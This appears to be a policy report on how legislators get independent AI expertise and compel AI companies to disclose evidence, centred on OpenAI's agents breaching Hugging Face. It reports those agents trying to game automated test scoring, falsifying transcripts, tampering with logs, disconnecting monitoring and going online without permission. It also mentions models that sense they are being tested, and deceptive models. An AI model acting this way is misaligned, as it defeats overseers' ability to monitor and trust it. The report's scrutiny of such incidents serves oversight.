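The European Union's AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, has the legal power to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and demand access to them. The British and American institutes lack this power. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the office and can formally warn it when a model seems to pose a serious risk across the EU.

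The European Parliament can draw on this work only indirectly. National authorities can call on the panel's experts, sometimes for a fee, but the AI Act gives the Parliament no similar right. Its committees can invite AI Office officials to answer questions, and two committees set up a joint group to monitor how the Commission applies the Act. A member who wants a particular model studied would still have to go through the Parliament's own technology panel, STOA, which has no power to demand access.

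### On what terms did METR investigate OpenAI?

Outside evaluators can testify without a minister's permission, which makes them attractive witnesses. Two of them, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, appeared at the Senate hearing of 30 September 2026. But evaluators rely on companies for access to what they testify about.

Daniel Kokotajlo told the same senators that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), confirms the six days and states that the earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.

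The investigators also give details that make OpenAI look better. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they had questioned how it put together the data and pointed out that the data were incomplete. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent. Kokotajlo was right about the limits but left out that OpenAI had loosened them when METR asked.

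The limits on what METR could examine probably mattered more than the number of days it had. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary, that the agreement covered only those three subjects. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and METR couldn't examine why because of these limits.

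METR learned enough from what it could study to correct early reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI hadn't released, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent. A legislator who asked OpenAI for its safety case for GPT-5.6 would therefore have been asking about a model that accounted for little of the activity.

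The investigation had practical weaknesses too. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. Unlike most company witnesses, they list the weaknesses in their own work, but a senator should still treat their totals as good estimates.

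| Body | What gives it access to models | What limits publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Ministers' control, and what it has agreed with developers | The government, roughly $80–90 million a year |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements, except for models anyone can download | White House instructions and classification | Congress, $10 million a year, plus a loan |
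| EU AI Office | The AI Act | The Commission and rules on trade secrets | The EU budget |
| METR at OpenAI | An agreement covering one incident | OpenAI's right to redact non-public information | Donors, plus about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |

### Does relying on a company limit what an evaluator says?

METR didn't charge OpenAI, and its policy is not to take payment for such assessments. Its largest known grant, $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, and Apollo have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has argued for a stronger US centre.

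None of this shows that a donor changed a finding. But many funders of AI safety research already believe that advanced AI is dangerous, and a committee should know this when it invites the groups they support, just as it would ask about the funders of a trade association whose witness it invited.

Free use of OpenAI's models is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because METR couldn't spend it on salaries. But the investigators needed that access to get through so much material so quickly, which means OpenAI supplied both the evidence and many of the tools for analysing it.

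Access is a bigger problem than money. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version for the company quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than a hundred times, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations. METR states at the front that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. That is reassuring, but readers can't check it themselves.

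METR also admits that its relationship with the company affected the report. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

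The admission makes similar reassurances from less open evaluators look weaker, but nobody outside METR and OpenAI knows which sentences the investigators softened. The worry they describe would apply to any evaluator that hopes to be invited back, whether or not it accepts fees. The terms can also be stricter than they were in this case. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it before publication.

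Still, an evaluator can clearly say damaging things and keep working. In May 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily, and Anthropic printed the advice in its system card. Hobbhahn's warnings to the Senate about deceptive models were not good publicity for the companies whose models Apollo tests. But Anthropic printed Apollo's advice alongside a finished model that it said was better, so the advice did the company less harm than a warning about the product it was selling would have done.

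METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with broad access. US air crash investigations work roughly this way. The manufacturer helps with the technical work, but government investigators can subpoena records, and they write the findings. An evaluator with similar powers would have less reason to worry about whether a developer will invite it back.

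Until then, a committee can ask an outside evaluator about the terms of its work before asking about the findings. It can ask which subjects the company ruled out, what the evaluator requested but didn't get, and whether anyone at the company asked it to change a conclusion. OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, so senators could have asked Painter in public whether METR had tried to examine OpenAI's safeguards and who had refused.

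## Do fellows and seconded technologists give independent advice?

Fellows are scientists and engineers who work in Congress for about a year while a charity, a scientific society or another donor pays them. In some senators' offices, a fellow can read METR's report and its footnotes, which someone in the office has to do before the senator can ask what OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation. The office gets an expert for free, and the expert doesn't need an AI company's goodwill to do the job.

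Fellows still aren't independent of everyone. Some donors have strong views about AI, the member decides what the fellow works on, and many fellows will soon be looking for another job, perhaps at a technology company.

### How technologists get into a legislature

Travis Moore, a former House aide, founded the nonprofit TechCongress, which had placed 140 technologists in congressional offices by February 2026, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a Roll Call column reposted on Qoshe. Early-career fellows stay for 11 months and those with at least eight years' experience for 13, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Fellows spend three weeks in training and about three more finding an office, which leaves an early-career fellow roughly nine and a half months to work there. TechCongress arranges the meetings, but the fellow and the office choose each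 other.

TechCongress aims to place equal numbers of fellows with each party. Of the 15 fellows listed in its *Where They're Serving* (2026), eight joined Democrats, six joined Republicans and one joined the House Appropriations Committee. Nine had job descriptions that mentioned AI, covering subjects such as energy, jobs and national security. None of the descriptions mentions testing frontier models. Even Representative Lori Trahan, who had helped write a draft law on those models, had a fellow working on privacy.

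The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people to work for one or two years in congressional offices, government agencies or think tanks, after ten weeks of part-time training. It focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

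The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest of these programmes and sent its first fellows to Congress in 1973. Most fellows have doctorates, and many are paid by a partner society for their field, such as physics or chemistry. The California Council on Science and Technology runs a similar programme for California's legislature, and several other states have copied it.

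The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains people who already work for Congress or the administration, according to Transformer. Fellows keep their jobs and salaries, so no donor pays them to advise a member, but the foundation chooses what they learn.

In Britain, doctoral students can spend three months at POST, usually writing a briefing. Select committees can also appoint specialist advisers, often academics, to help with an inquiry. Parliament pays the advisers by the day, and the committee publishes their declarations of interest.

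| Route | Number | Length of stay | Who pays | Who decides where they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | 11 or 13 months | Foundations and other donors | The fellow and the office |
| Horizon | 15 in Congress, by the Washington Examiner's count | 1–2 years | Foundations and other donors | The fellow and the host |
| AAAS | Roughly 30 a year in Congress | 1 year | AAAS, scientific societies and other donors | The fellow and the office |
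| California | Roughly 10–15 a year | 1 year | Mostly foundations | The council, after interviews |
| POST fellowships | Varies | 3 months | Research councils, societies and charities | POST |
| UK specialist advisers | Varies by committee | Usually one inquiry, part-time | Parliament | The committee |

The American programmes have to rely on conflict-of-interest rules because someone outside Congress pays the fellows. TechCongress fellows sign a statement that they have no interest that would significantly impair their objectivity or give anyone an unfair competitive advantage. The statement also covers the interests of partners and dependants. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows work that would benefit their sponsor, apart from the fellow's own education. This guidance is easy to apply when the sponsor is a company that wants a contract, but much harder when it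 is a foundation that wants Congress to worry more about AI.

### Preparing a member for a hearing

A TechCongress job description reprinted by America's Future (2026) lists writing legislation and organising committee hearings among the duties. If, for example, Anthropic agreed to testify about its Mythos 5.2 model, a fellow would read the system card and look for a claim that matters to the committee and that the member could explain to a voter.

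The fellow might pick out the automated audit, where awareness of being tested seemed to affect something Mythos did in 43 percent of transcripts. That doesn't mean the model hid bad behaviour 43 percent of the time. If the member said it did, the witness could spend the next minute correcting the mistake, and people would remember the correction. It would be safer to ask how Anthropic knows that the model behaves just as well when it doesn't suspect a test.

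The witness would probably answer that the company also monitors the model in real use, so the fellow would write a follow-up question asking how often that monitoring had caught something the audit missed. The member might have ten minutes for a briefing between votes, enough to learn one number, what it doesn't mean and what to ask next. During the hearing, the fellow could sit behind the member and pass a note if the answer left something out. Afterwards, the fellow could draft written questions asking for the transcripts, or at least a breakdown of them.

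None of this requires unpublished evidence, which fellows have no special right to see. TechCongress doesn't require its fellows to have a security clearance, but it warns them that committees that do may be reluctant to take them. Lacking a clearance is a bigger handicap now that the government is developing classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

### The Zuckerberg hearings and a letter about forged email

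The best account of what fellows do is Shorr's (2018) evaluation of the TechCongress fellowship, *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of the congressional staff who supervised them. One fellow had just prepared a member for the April 2018 hearings with Mark Zuckerberg, held after Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data came to light.

The fellow was proud of that office's questions and thought the office was an outlier. The fellow found it "hard to feel anything but disappointed with the level of scrutiny" across the ten hours of testimony, and believed most members had failed to question Zuckerberg critically because their offices had no technical staff.

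Anyone who watched the hearings could agree that many questions were weak. Whether the fellow's own office asked better ones is harder to check, because Shorr promised the interviewees confidentiality and doesn't print the questions. Technical ignorance also can't fully explain the weak questions, since members had only four or five minutes each and a fellow can't stop a member from using that time to make a speech.

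A letter is easier to trace from request to result. In 2017, the privacy researcher Chris Soghoian was the TechCongress fellow in Senator Ron Wyden's office. That July, Wyden wrote to the Department of Homeland Security asking it to require federal agencies to adopt DMARC, a standard that helps email providers reject messages with forged sender addresses. In October, the department ordered agencies to adopt it.

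The letter named a particular standard and the department that could impose it, details a technologist can supply but most aides can't. Nobody seems to have published who drafted the letter, and the department may already have been considering the order. Still, Wyden's office valued Soghoian enough to hire him permanently.

Fellows also help in private meetings with companies and other interested groups. Shorr calls them "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors" in this role, and both fellows and supervisors said this was useful. For example, a fellow can ask during a company briefing why the company tested one version of a model and released another.

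### Do fellows make Congress better at this?

Seven of the ten fellows Shorr interviewed had used letters to companies or agencies to influence policy. Six had helped staff hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Fellows could usually take on serious work within two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had not made legally required updates to its privacy protections.

The evaluation is less useful for judging whether the programme improved oversight. Shorr, who designed it with Moore, writes that unlike a typical evaluation, it didn't look for weaknesses. A separate, confidential report covered possible changes to how TechCongress operates. The interviews took place in 2018, before any fellow could have worked on a frontier model. They explain well how a fellow becomes useful to an office, but they don't show that the office asked better questions.

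One supervisor preferred TechCongress fellows to AAAS fellows, who seemed to have trouble moving beyond their research specialty. That is one person's opinion, and specialization could be an advantage on AI, since a machine-learning researcher who knows little else may be well suited to reading a system card. One fellow worried about the opposite problem, becoming overconfident about subjects outside their expertise. A telecommunications engineer, for example, may know no more about alignment evaluations than the office's other aides.

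By December 2025, 35 of 130 fellows (27 percent) had gone on to permanent congressional jobs (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025)). One of them, Ilona Bodnar, became a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. One of the committee's subcommittees later held the "Rogue AI" hearing, but there is no public record of whether Bodnar worked on it.

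About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry, mostly in policy jobs. Those who return to industry may well take useful knowledge of Congress with them, but a fellow who hopes to join an AI company's policy team next has a reason not to embarrass that company, whoever pays the stipend.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that all the fellows who had finished Horizon's programme were still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, acknowledges that it is too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers. The figure includes policy work outside government, so it doesn't show how many experts Congress kept.

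There is no good recent count of technically trained congressional staff. Moore used to say that when he started TechCongress he could find only seven among about 3,500 legislative staff, but he was making the case for his own programme. Some committees have much more technical expertise. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who then chaired the House science committee, said in 2019 that many of its staff had doctorates and that they helped other members' offices (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology).

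Members' own offices have far less expertise. Irwin (2026) reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is …* that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI in October 2026. Most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, who prepare briefings that members' aides adapt. The majority party hires most of those staff, so Congress can lose some of its few AI experts when control changes hands.

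Researchers could learn more by comparing the questions a member asks company witnesses before, during and after a fellow's stay. TechCongress publishes where its fellows work, so this wouldn't be hard to start. But offices that ask for a fellow are probably more interested in technology already, and a member's questions may also change because of a new committee seat or a new incident.

### The dispute over who pays

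In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, placed through Horizon, in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to possible catastrophes and away from the harm AI was already doing.

Open Philanthropy set up the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class. Open Philanthropy also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months.

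In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows AAAS had placed in the Senate. These companies had a direct financial interest in the laws the fellows' offices were writing. Open Philanthropy's interest was mainly ideological. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and many support limits on selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia has lobbied against those limits.

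The Washington Examiner's article about Horizon quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accusing the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" and calling this a conflict of interest. That description fits the AAAS fellows better than Horizon's. Horizon's biggest known backer is an individual, not an AI company, and some of the causes he supports would cost AI companies money. But he invested early in Anthropic, so he isn't neutral either.

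It is hard to show that any donor's money changed a policy. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and then, in August 2025, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill.

A fellow may well have worked on the bill. But an office that already wants tighter controls on China may choose a fellow who agrees, and that fellow would improve the bill's drafting without changing the senator's mind. To find out whether the fellow changed Banks's mind, one would need to know what he planned to do before the fellow arrived.

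Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't select fellows for their ideology and lets the host office decide what they do. Its fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them. Some Horizon fellows have also published essays against the most apocalyptic arguments about AI.

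These are reasonable safeguards against a donor giving orders, but they do less about a donor who can influence advice by choosing what to fund. A foundation that believes AI is dangerous can pay for many more AI specialists than Congress would otherwise have, and expect some of them to reach the same conclusion. Critics and defenders of Horizon could both accept this and still disagree about whether it is a problem. If Congress has almost nobody who can interpret an AI evaluation, even a specialist with leanings may leave a member better informed, as long as the member knows about those leanings and also hears from someone else.

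TechCongress has stricter rules. It says it accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and that no funder provides more than 20 percent of its budget. Outsiders can partly check the 20 percent limit. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists a 2026 grant of $450,000 over 40 months, or $135,000 a year. TechCongress has advertised a senior stipend of $96,750, and seven of its 2026 fellows were senior, so the yearly grant money equals just under a fifth of their stipends alone and a smaller share of the whole budget.

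### What has changed since 2023

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon would have to raise money from many more sources. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants compiled from tax filings, shows that it did. The grants from 2022 to 2024 total about $30 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that in 2023, but the list shows no grant from the foundation in 2024.

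The donors are still hard to identify. About 59 percent of the total came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds, including the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Donors put money into these funds and recommend where it should go, but the filings list only the organisation. The 2024 money could therefore have come from new supporters or from some of the old ones. Horizon could settle this by publishing the names of all its large donors.

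Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics consider the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. A Republican office may now hesitate to take a Horizon fellow, however good. If only Democrats took them, Republicans would have fewer experts and more reason to distrust the programme.

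The member a fellow works for also influences the advice, and arguments about donors can distract from this. One fellow told Shorr that most members and staff avoid pressing companies or agencies harder than their party usually does. One supervisor didn't let fellows work on politically charged subjects. A fellow can tell a senator privately that a favourite witness is wrong, but the senator decides whether anyone else hears it. Fellows' advice may therefore be independent of AI companies, but it isn't the public, nonpartisan assessment that a technology office can provide.

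### Could Congress hire these people itself?

Research engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI can earn more than $300,000 a year before stock, judging by job advertisements from 2025. A House member has roughly $2 million a year to cover up to 18 permanent staff, travel, offices and all other expenses. Hiring one engineer at that salary would use about 15 percent of the budget.

Congress already had tight budgets before the AI boom. In 2019, Frank Lucas, then the senior Republican on the House science committee, told colleagues he had watched office and committee budgets shrink, along with Congress's ability to pay and keep staff.

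Fellowships pay more than many congressional jobs but far less than AI companies. Horizon's basic salary was $105,000 in 2023, and Grantable lists the salary for the 2026 class as $113,000. For 2027, Horizon advertised salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Zwetsloot had warned that very high pay would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. The new top rate may attract more experienced specialists, but it could make that problem worse.

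Recruiting technical staff is also less difficult than the pay gap with AI companies makes it look. Congress needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one and explain the difference to a busy politician, and they don't have to be able to build a frontier model. Many academic researchers who could do this earn much less than $300,000. The fellowships have also shown that some engineers will take a large pay cut for a few years of public service.

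Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly positive, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he told Transformer that they also expose a weakness, and asked why Congress relies on private money for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Zwetsloot as saying that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that government needs permanent experts.

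Kosar is right that Congress can afford specialists. A 2026 Horizon fellow's pay, health support and training money came to about $131,000. At that rate, one specialist for each of the 36 standing committees in the House and Senate would cost about $4.7 million a year, less than the $6 million that supporters have requested to restart the Office of Technology Assessment. The obstacle is mostly political, since voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

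Free fellows could prolong the problem, because an office that can get a new one every January has less reason to spend its own budget on a permanent expert. TechCongress instead expects that offices will want to keep a technologist once they have seen what one can do. Thirty-five fellows stayed, which suggests that this sometimes happens, but nobody knows how many of those offices would have hired someone anyway.

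Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is directly recruiting an adviser to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. He already has an aide who covers AI among other subjects. Moran's bill on incident reporting would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach. But he doesn't sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so the new adviser may have few chances to prepare him to question a developer.

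## What can a legislature compel an AI company to disclose?

Moran's new adviser won't be able to make an AI company disclose more than it already publishes. Congressional committees can, though they rarely use their full powers. A legislature can request evidence by letter, order a company to produce it, or pass a law requiring all large developers to disclose it regularly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress tried most of the gentler methods on OpenAI, with uneven results.

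### Letters

Any legislator can write to a company, and a company that ignores the letter risks little more than bad publicity. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts, and asked it to publish the logs of the breach. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published the questions, which are far more precise than most of those asked at hearings. OpenAI answered on 31 August, a week late. Two days later Casar (2026) told Altman that the reply was "insufficient".

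| What the members asked | What would have answered it | What OpenAI gave, by Casar's account |
|---|---|---|
| How often had models reached the internet from training or tests without permission? | A number | A footnote about earlier activity in May and June, without a count |
| In which earlier tests had monitoring systems been disconnected? | A description of each case | Nothing |
| How had OpenAI classified the models' risk under its own safety policy? | The level, the date, who decided and whether the required safeguards were in place | Nothing |
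| What task prompt and scoring incentives did the models get? | The original text | Descriptions in published reports |
| Had OpenAI told any government agency about the breach? | The names of the agencies | No names |
| Would OpenAI guarantee that nothing similar would happen again? | A promise | Nothing |

Most of these questions asked for evidence, but OpenAI seems to have supplied little new evidence. It referred the members to a conference talk, its own blog, and reports by METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar acknowledged that the reply revealed significant security mistakes, including poor isolation of the test environment.

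Casar is not a neutral judge, since he is sponsoring a House bill to ban superintelligent AI, but anyone can easily check whether a reply contains a number. The members also made it easier for OpenAI to answer selectively by letting it describe the models' reasoning instead of providing it, and by mixing requests for records with a request for a guarantee that no honest company could give.

OpenAI was answering individual members of Congress, not a committee, so the law against lying to congressional investigations probably wouldn't apply to a false statement in its reply.

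In another letter to Altman, dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). This is a good question because the investigators can confirm or dispute the answer. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had given them data on a single week, whereas Casar had given the period as 26 June to 13 July. Such a discrepancy lets a company devote its reply to correcting the senator, and a call to METR would probably have cleared it up.

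On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The request addresses both the access gap and the expertise gap, because those agencies employ people who can read logs. But Van Hollen, a Democrat in a Republican-controlled Senate, couldn't enforce it, and the agencies answer to the president, not to Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report, but didn't say, in the statement ABC News quotes, whether the agencies would get access.

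British legislators can write to companies too. A letter from a select committee's chair carries more weight than one from an ordinary member, because the committee normally publishes the correspondence and can summon the company if the answer is poor.

### Written follow-up questions

After a congressional hearing, any member of the committee, including minority-party members who had no say in choosing the witnesses, can send a witness written questions. The committee sets a deadline and normally prints the answers in the hearing's official record. The company's lawyers have weeks to draft the answers, so they tend to be more accurate but less revealing than spoken ones. If an answer is late or vague, the committee can ask again, recall the witness or issue a subpoena, but there is no automatic penalty.

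Facebook sent two Senate committees nearly 500 pages of answers after Mark Zuckerberg testified in April 2018. Many of the answers repeated the company's standard descriptions of its policies. A committee that wants evidence would do better to ask for a particular table or test result, since a missing table is easier to notice than a fact left out of 500 pages.

Only witnesses get these questions, so Altman also avoided them by declining to testify in September. The committee could still have sent him the same questions in a letter. British committees usually ask for "supplementary written evidence" after a session and publish what they receive.

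### Demands for documents

On 9 September, Senator Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records of its policies and of how it had dealt with rogue agents, all by 1 October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He also asked for internal communications about decisions by OpenAI's leaders, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*.

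Those communications matter because OpenAI and Hawley disagree about what the company's leaders understood. OpenAI says a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May but didn't grasp the implications. OpenAI resumed the tests in July after rebuilding the affected server. In a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), Hawley accuses the leadership of restarting them "without understanding what the agents were doing". Messages from May, June and early July might settle this disagreement, which the company's technical report can't do because its authors already knew the outcome when they wrote it.

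Hawley's deadline fell the day after his hearing, so unless OpenAI delivered the documents early, the senators questioned Painter and the other witnesses without them. Nobody seems to have published what, if anything, OpenAI gave Hawley.

A chair's demand for documents is legally still a request. Companies usually negotiate, offering to search more narrowly, deliver documents in batches over a few months, or let committee staff read a document without taking a copy. A request for a known document leaves less to negotiate. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its policies on conflicts of interest. The company could presumably find those in an afternoon, while finding every message about a two-month incident would take much longer.

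### Subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. Many House committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees often need the senior minority member's agreement or a vote. Casar and the other signatories couldn't subpoena OpenAI because they were in the minority.

If a company refuses, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to hold it in contempt. The Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute, and individuals face up to a year in jail. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. A company has no general right to keep trade secrets from a congressional committee, but it can argue that the request has no legitimate legislative purpose. Committees often agree to protect sensitive material.

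Enforcing a subpoena is slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed records from the head of Backpage, a website that it suspected of helping sex traffickers. He refused, the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime, which the subcommittee probably could not have learned from a voluntary request. But ten months is a long time to wait for evidence about a frontier model, because the developer may replace the model sooner, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks.

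The threat of a subpoena is often enough to get a witness to testify. ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (10 November 2026) reported that some members wanted to question Huang behind closed doors. He was due to give three House committees a transcribed interview on 1 December, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). In such an interview, committee members or staff question a witness in private, often for hours, and keep a full transcript. This format would suit questions about test logs much better than a hearing's five-minute rounds.

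Hendrix and Jackson note that Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Casar will then need to persuade a friendly committee chair instead of a hostile one. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so his investigation of OpenAI will depend on his successor. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so a company that receives one in December can sometimes wait for it to expire.

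British select committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records", but the punishments for refusing are mostly theoretical. The Commons last fined someone in 1666. In April 2019 it formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to testify to a committee, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

In practice, a committee also can't compel someone who stays abroad. In November 2018, a committee investigating Facebook learned that the founder of Six4Three, an American company suing Facebook, was visiting London. A Commons official ordered him to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and the committee published about 250 pages of them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a committee could reach its leaders more easily than OpenAI's.

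### The subpoena to SpaceXAI

The New York City Council's subpoena got a faster result than the Backpage subpoena. Tissera's *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that Menin used the council's subpoena power for the first time as speaker on 28 September 2026. She ordered Elon Musk or another SpaceXAI representative to appear. Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI missed the hearing on 5 October, the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the order, and the company then agreed to testify on 16 October.

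SpaceXAI sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs. Menin said she had used Grok, the company's chatbot, to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds, and asked how this was possible given its "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into that case. Menin could show that the safeguard can fail because anyone can use Grok, but she would have needed the company's records to find out how often it fails.

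The subpoena forced SpaceXAI to send a witness, but the witness couldn't explain the safeguards. The council might have learned more by ordering the company to send the head of its safety team or produce Grok's latest test results. Instead, the council returned to voluntary requests. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, complained that AI companies were "unable to produce answers to basic questions" and said the committee had follow-up letters ready, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

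### What three state laws require

With a disclosure law, legislators don't have to fight over each document. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. In California and New York, the main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In California, these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must generally describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney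 general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Any legislator can read those documents, including one in Washington or London. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They also send it regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company. The public can't obtain the reports or the summaries under the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, but they don't have to. From 2027 the legislature will get an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details, so members could learn how many there were but not which developers were involved.

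The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, so it would probably count only under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs, but the company's lawyers could dispute that this showed such a risk. A California legislator could ask the emergency office whether OpenAI filed a report.

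New York will also require developers to publish a framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. With the shorter deadline, officials will learn of incidents sooner, but the first reports may contain little, since OpenAI needed weeks to work out what its agents had done. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could tell legislators whether a company had followed its own framework, which the company's published summary can't establish. But a company could still pass an audit by following a weak framework. The audits will also be much less useful to a committee if it can't see the reasons for the auditor's conclusion.

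None of the three laws gives a member of Congress a right to the test logs behind a published summary. But they make it easier to ask for specific evidence, because a member can quote a company's framework and ask for the record showing that staff followed it.

### What whistleblowers add

Legislators can't request a document they don't know exists. In their August letter, Casar and his colleagues asked whether anyone had warned OpenAI that such an incident might happen. Two employees had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a 29 October letter signed by 20 House Democrats, which cites The New York Times. Executives reportedly answered that OpenAI needed to test quickly to keep to its release schedule. The members wrote that OpenAI's August reply didn't mention the warnings. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew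 of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the October letter.

If the report is right, it reveals a serious omission, and a committee now knows to ask for the warnings and the executives' replies. Those documents would also show whether the employees predicted this kind of breach or raised a more general concern.

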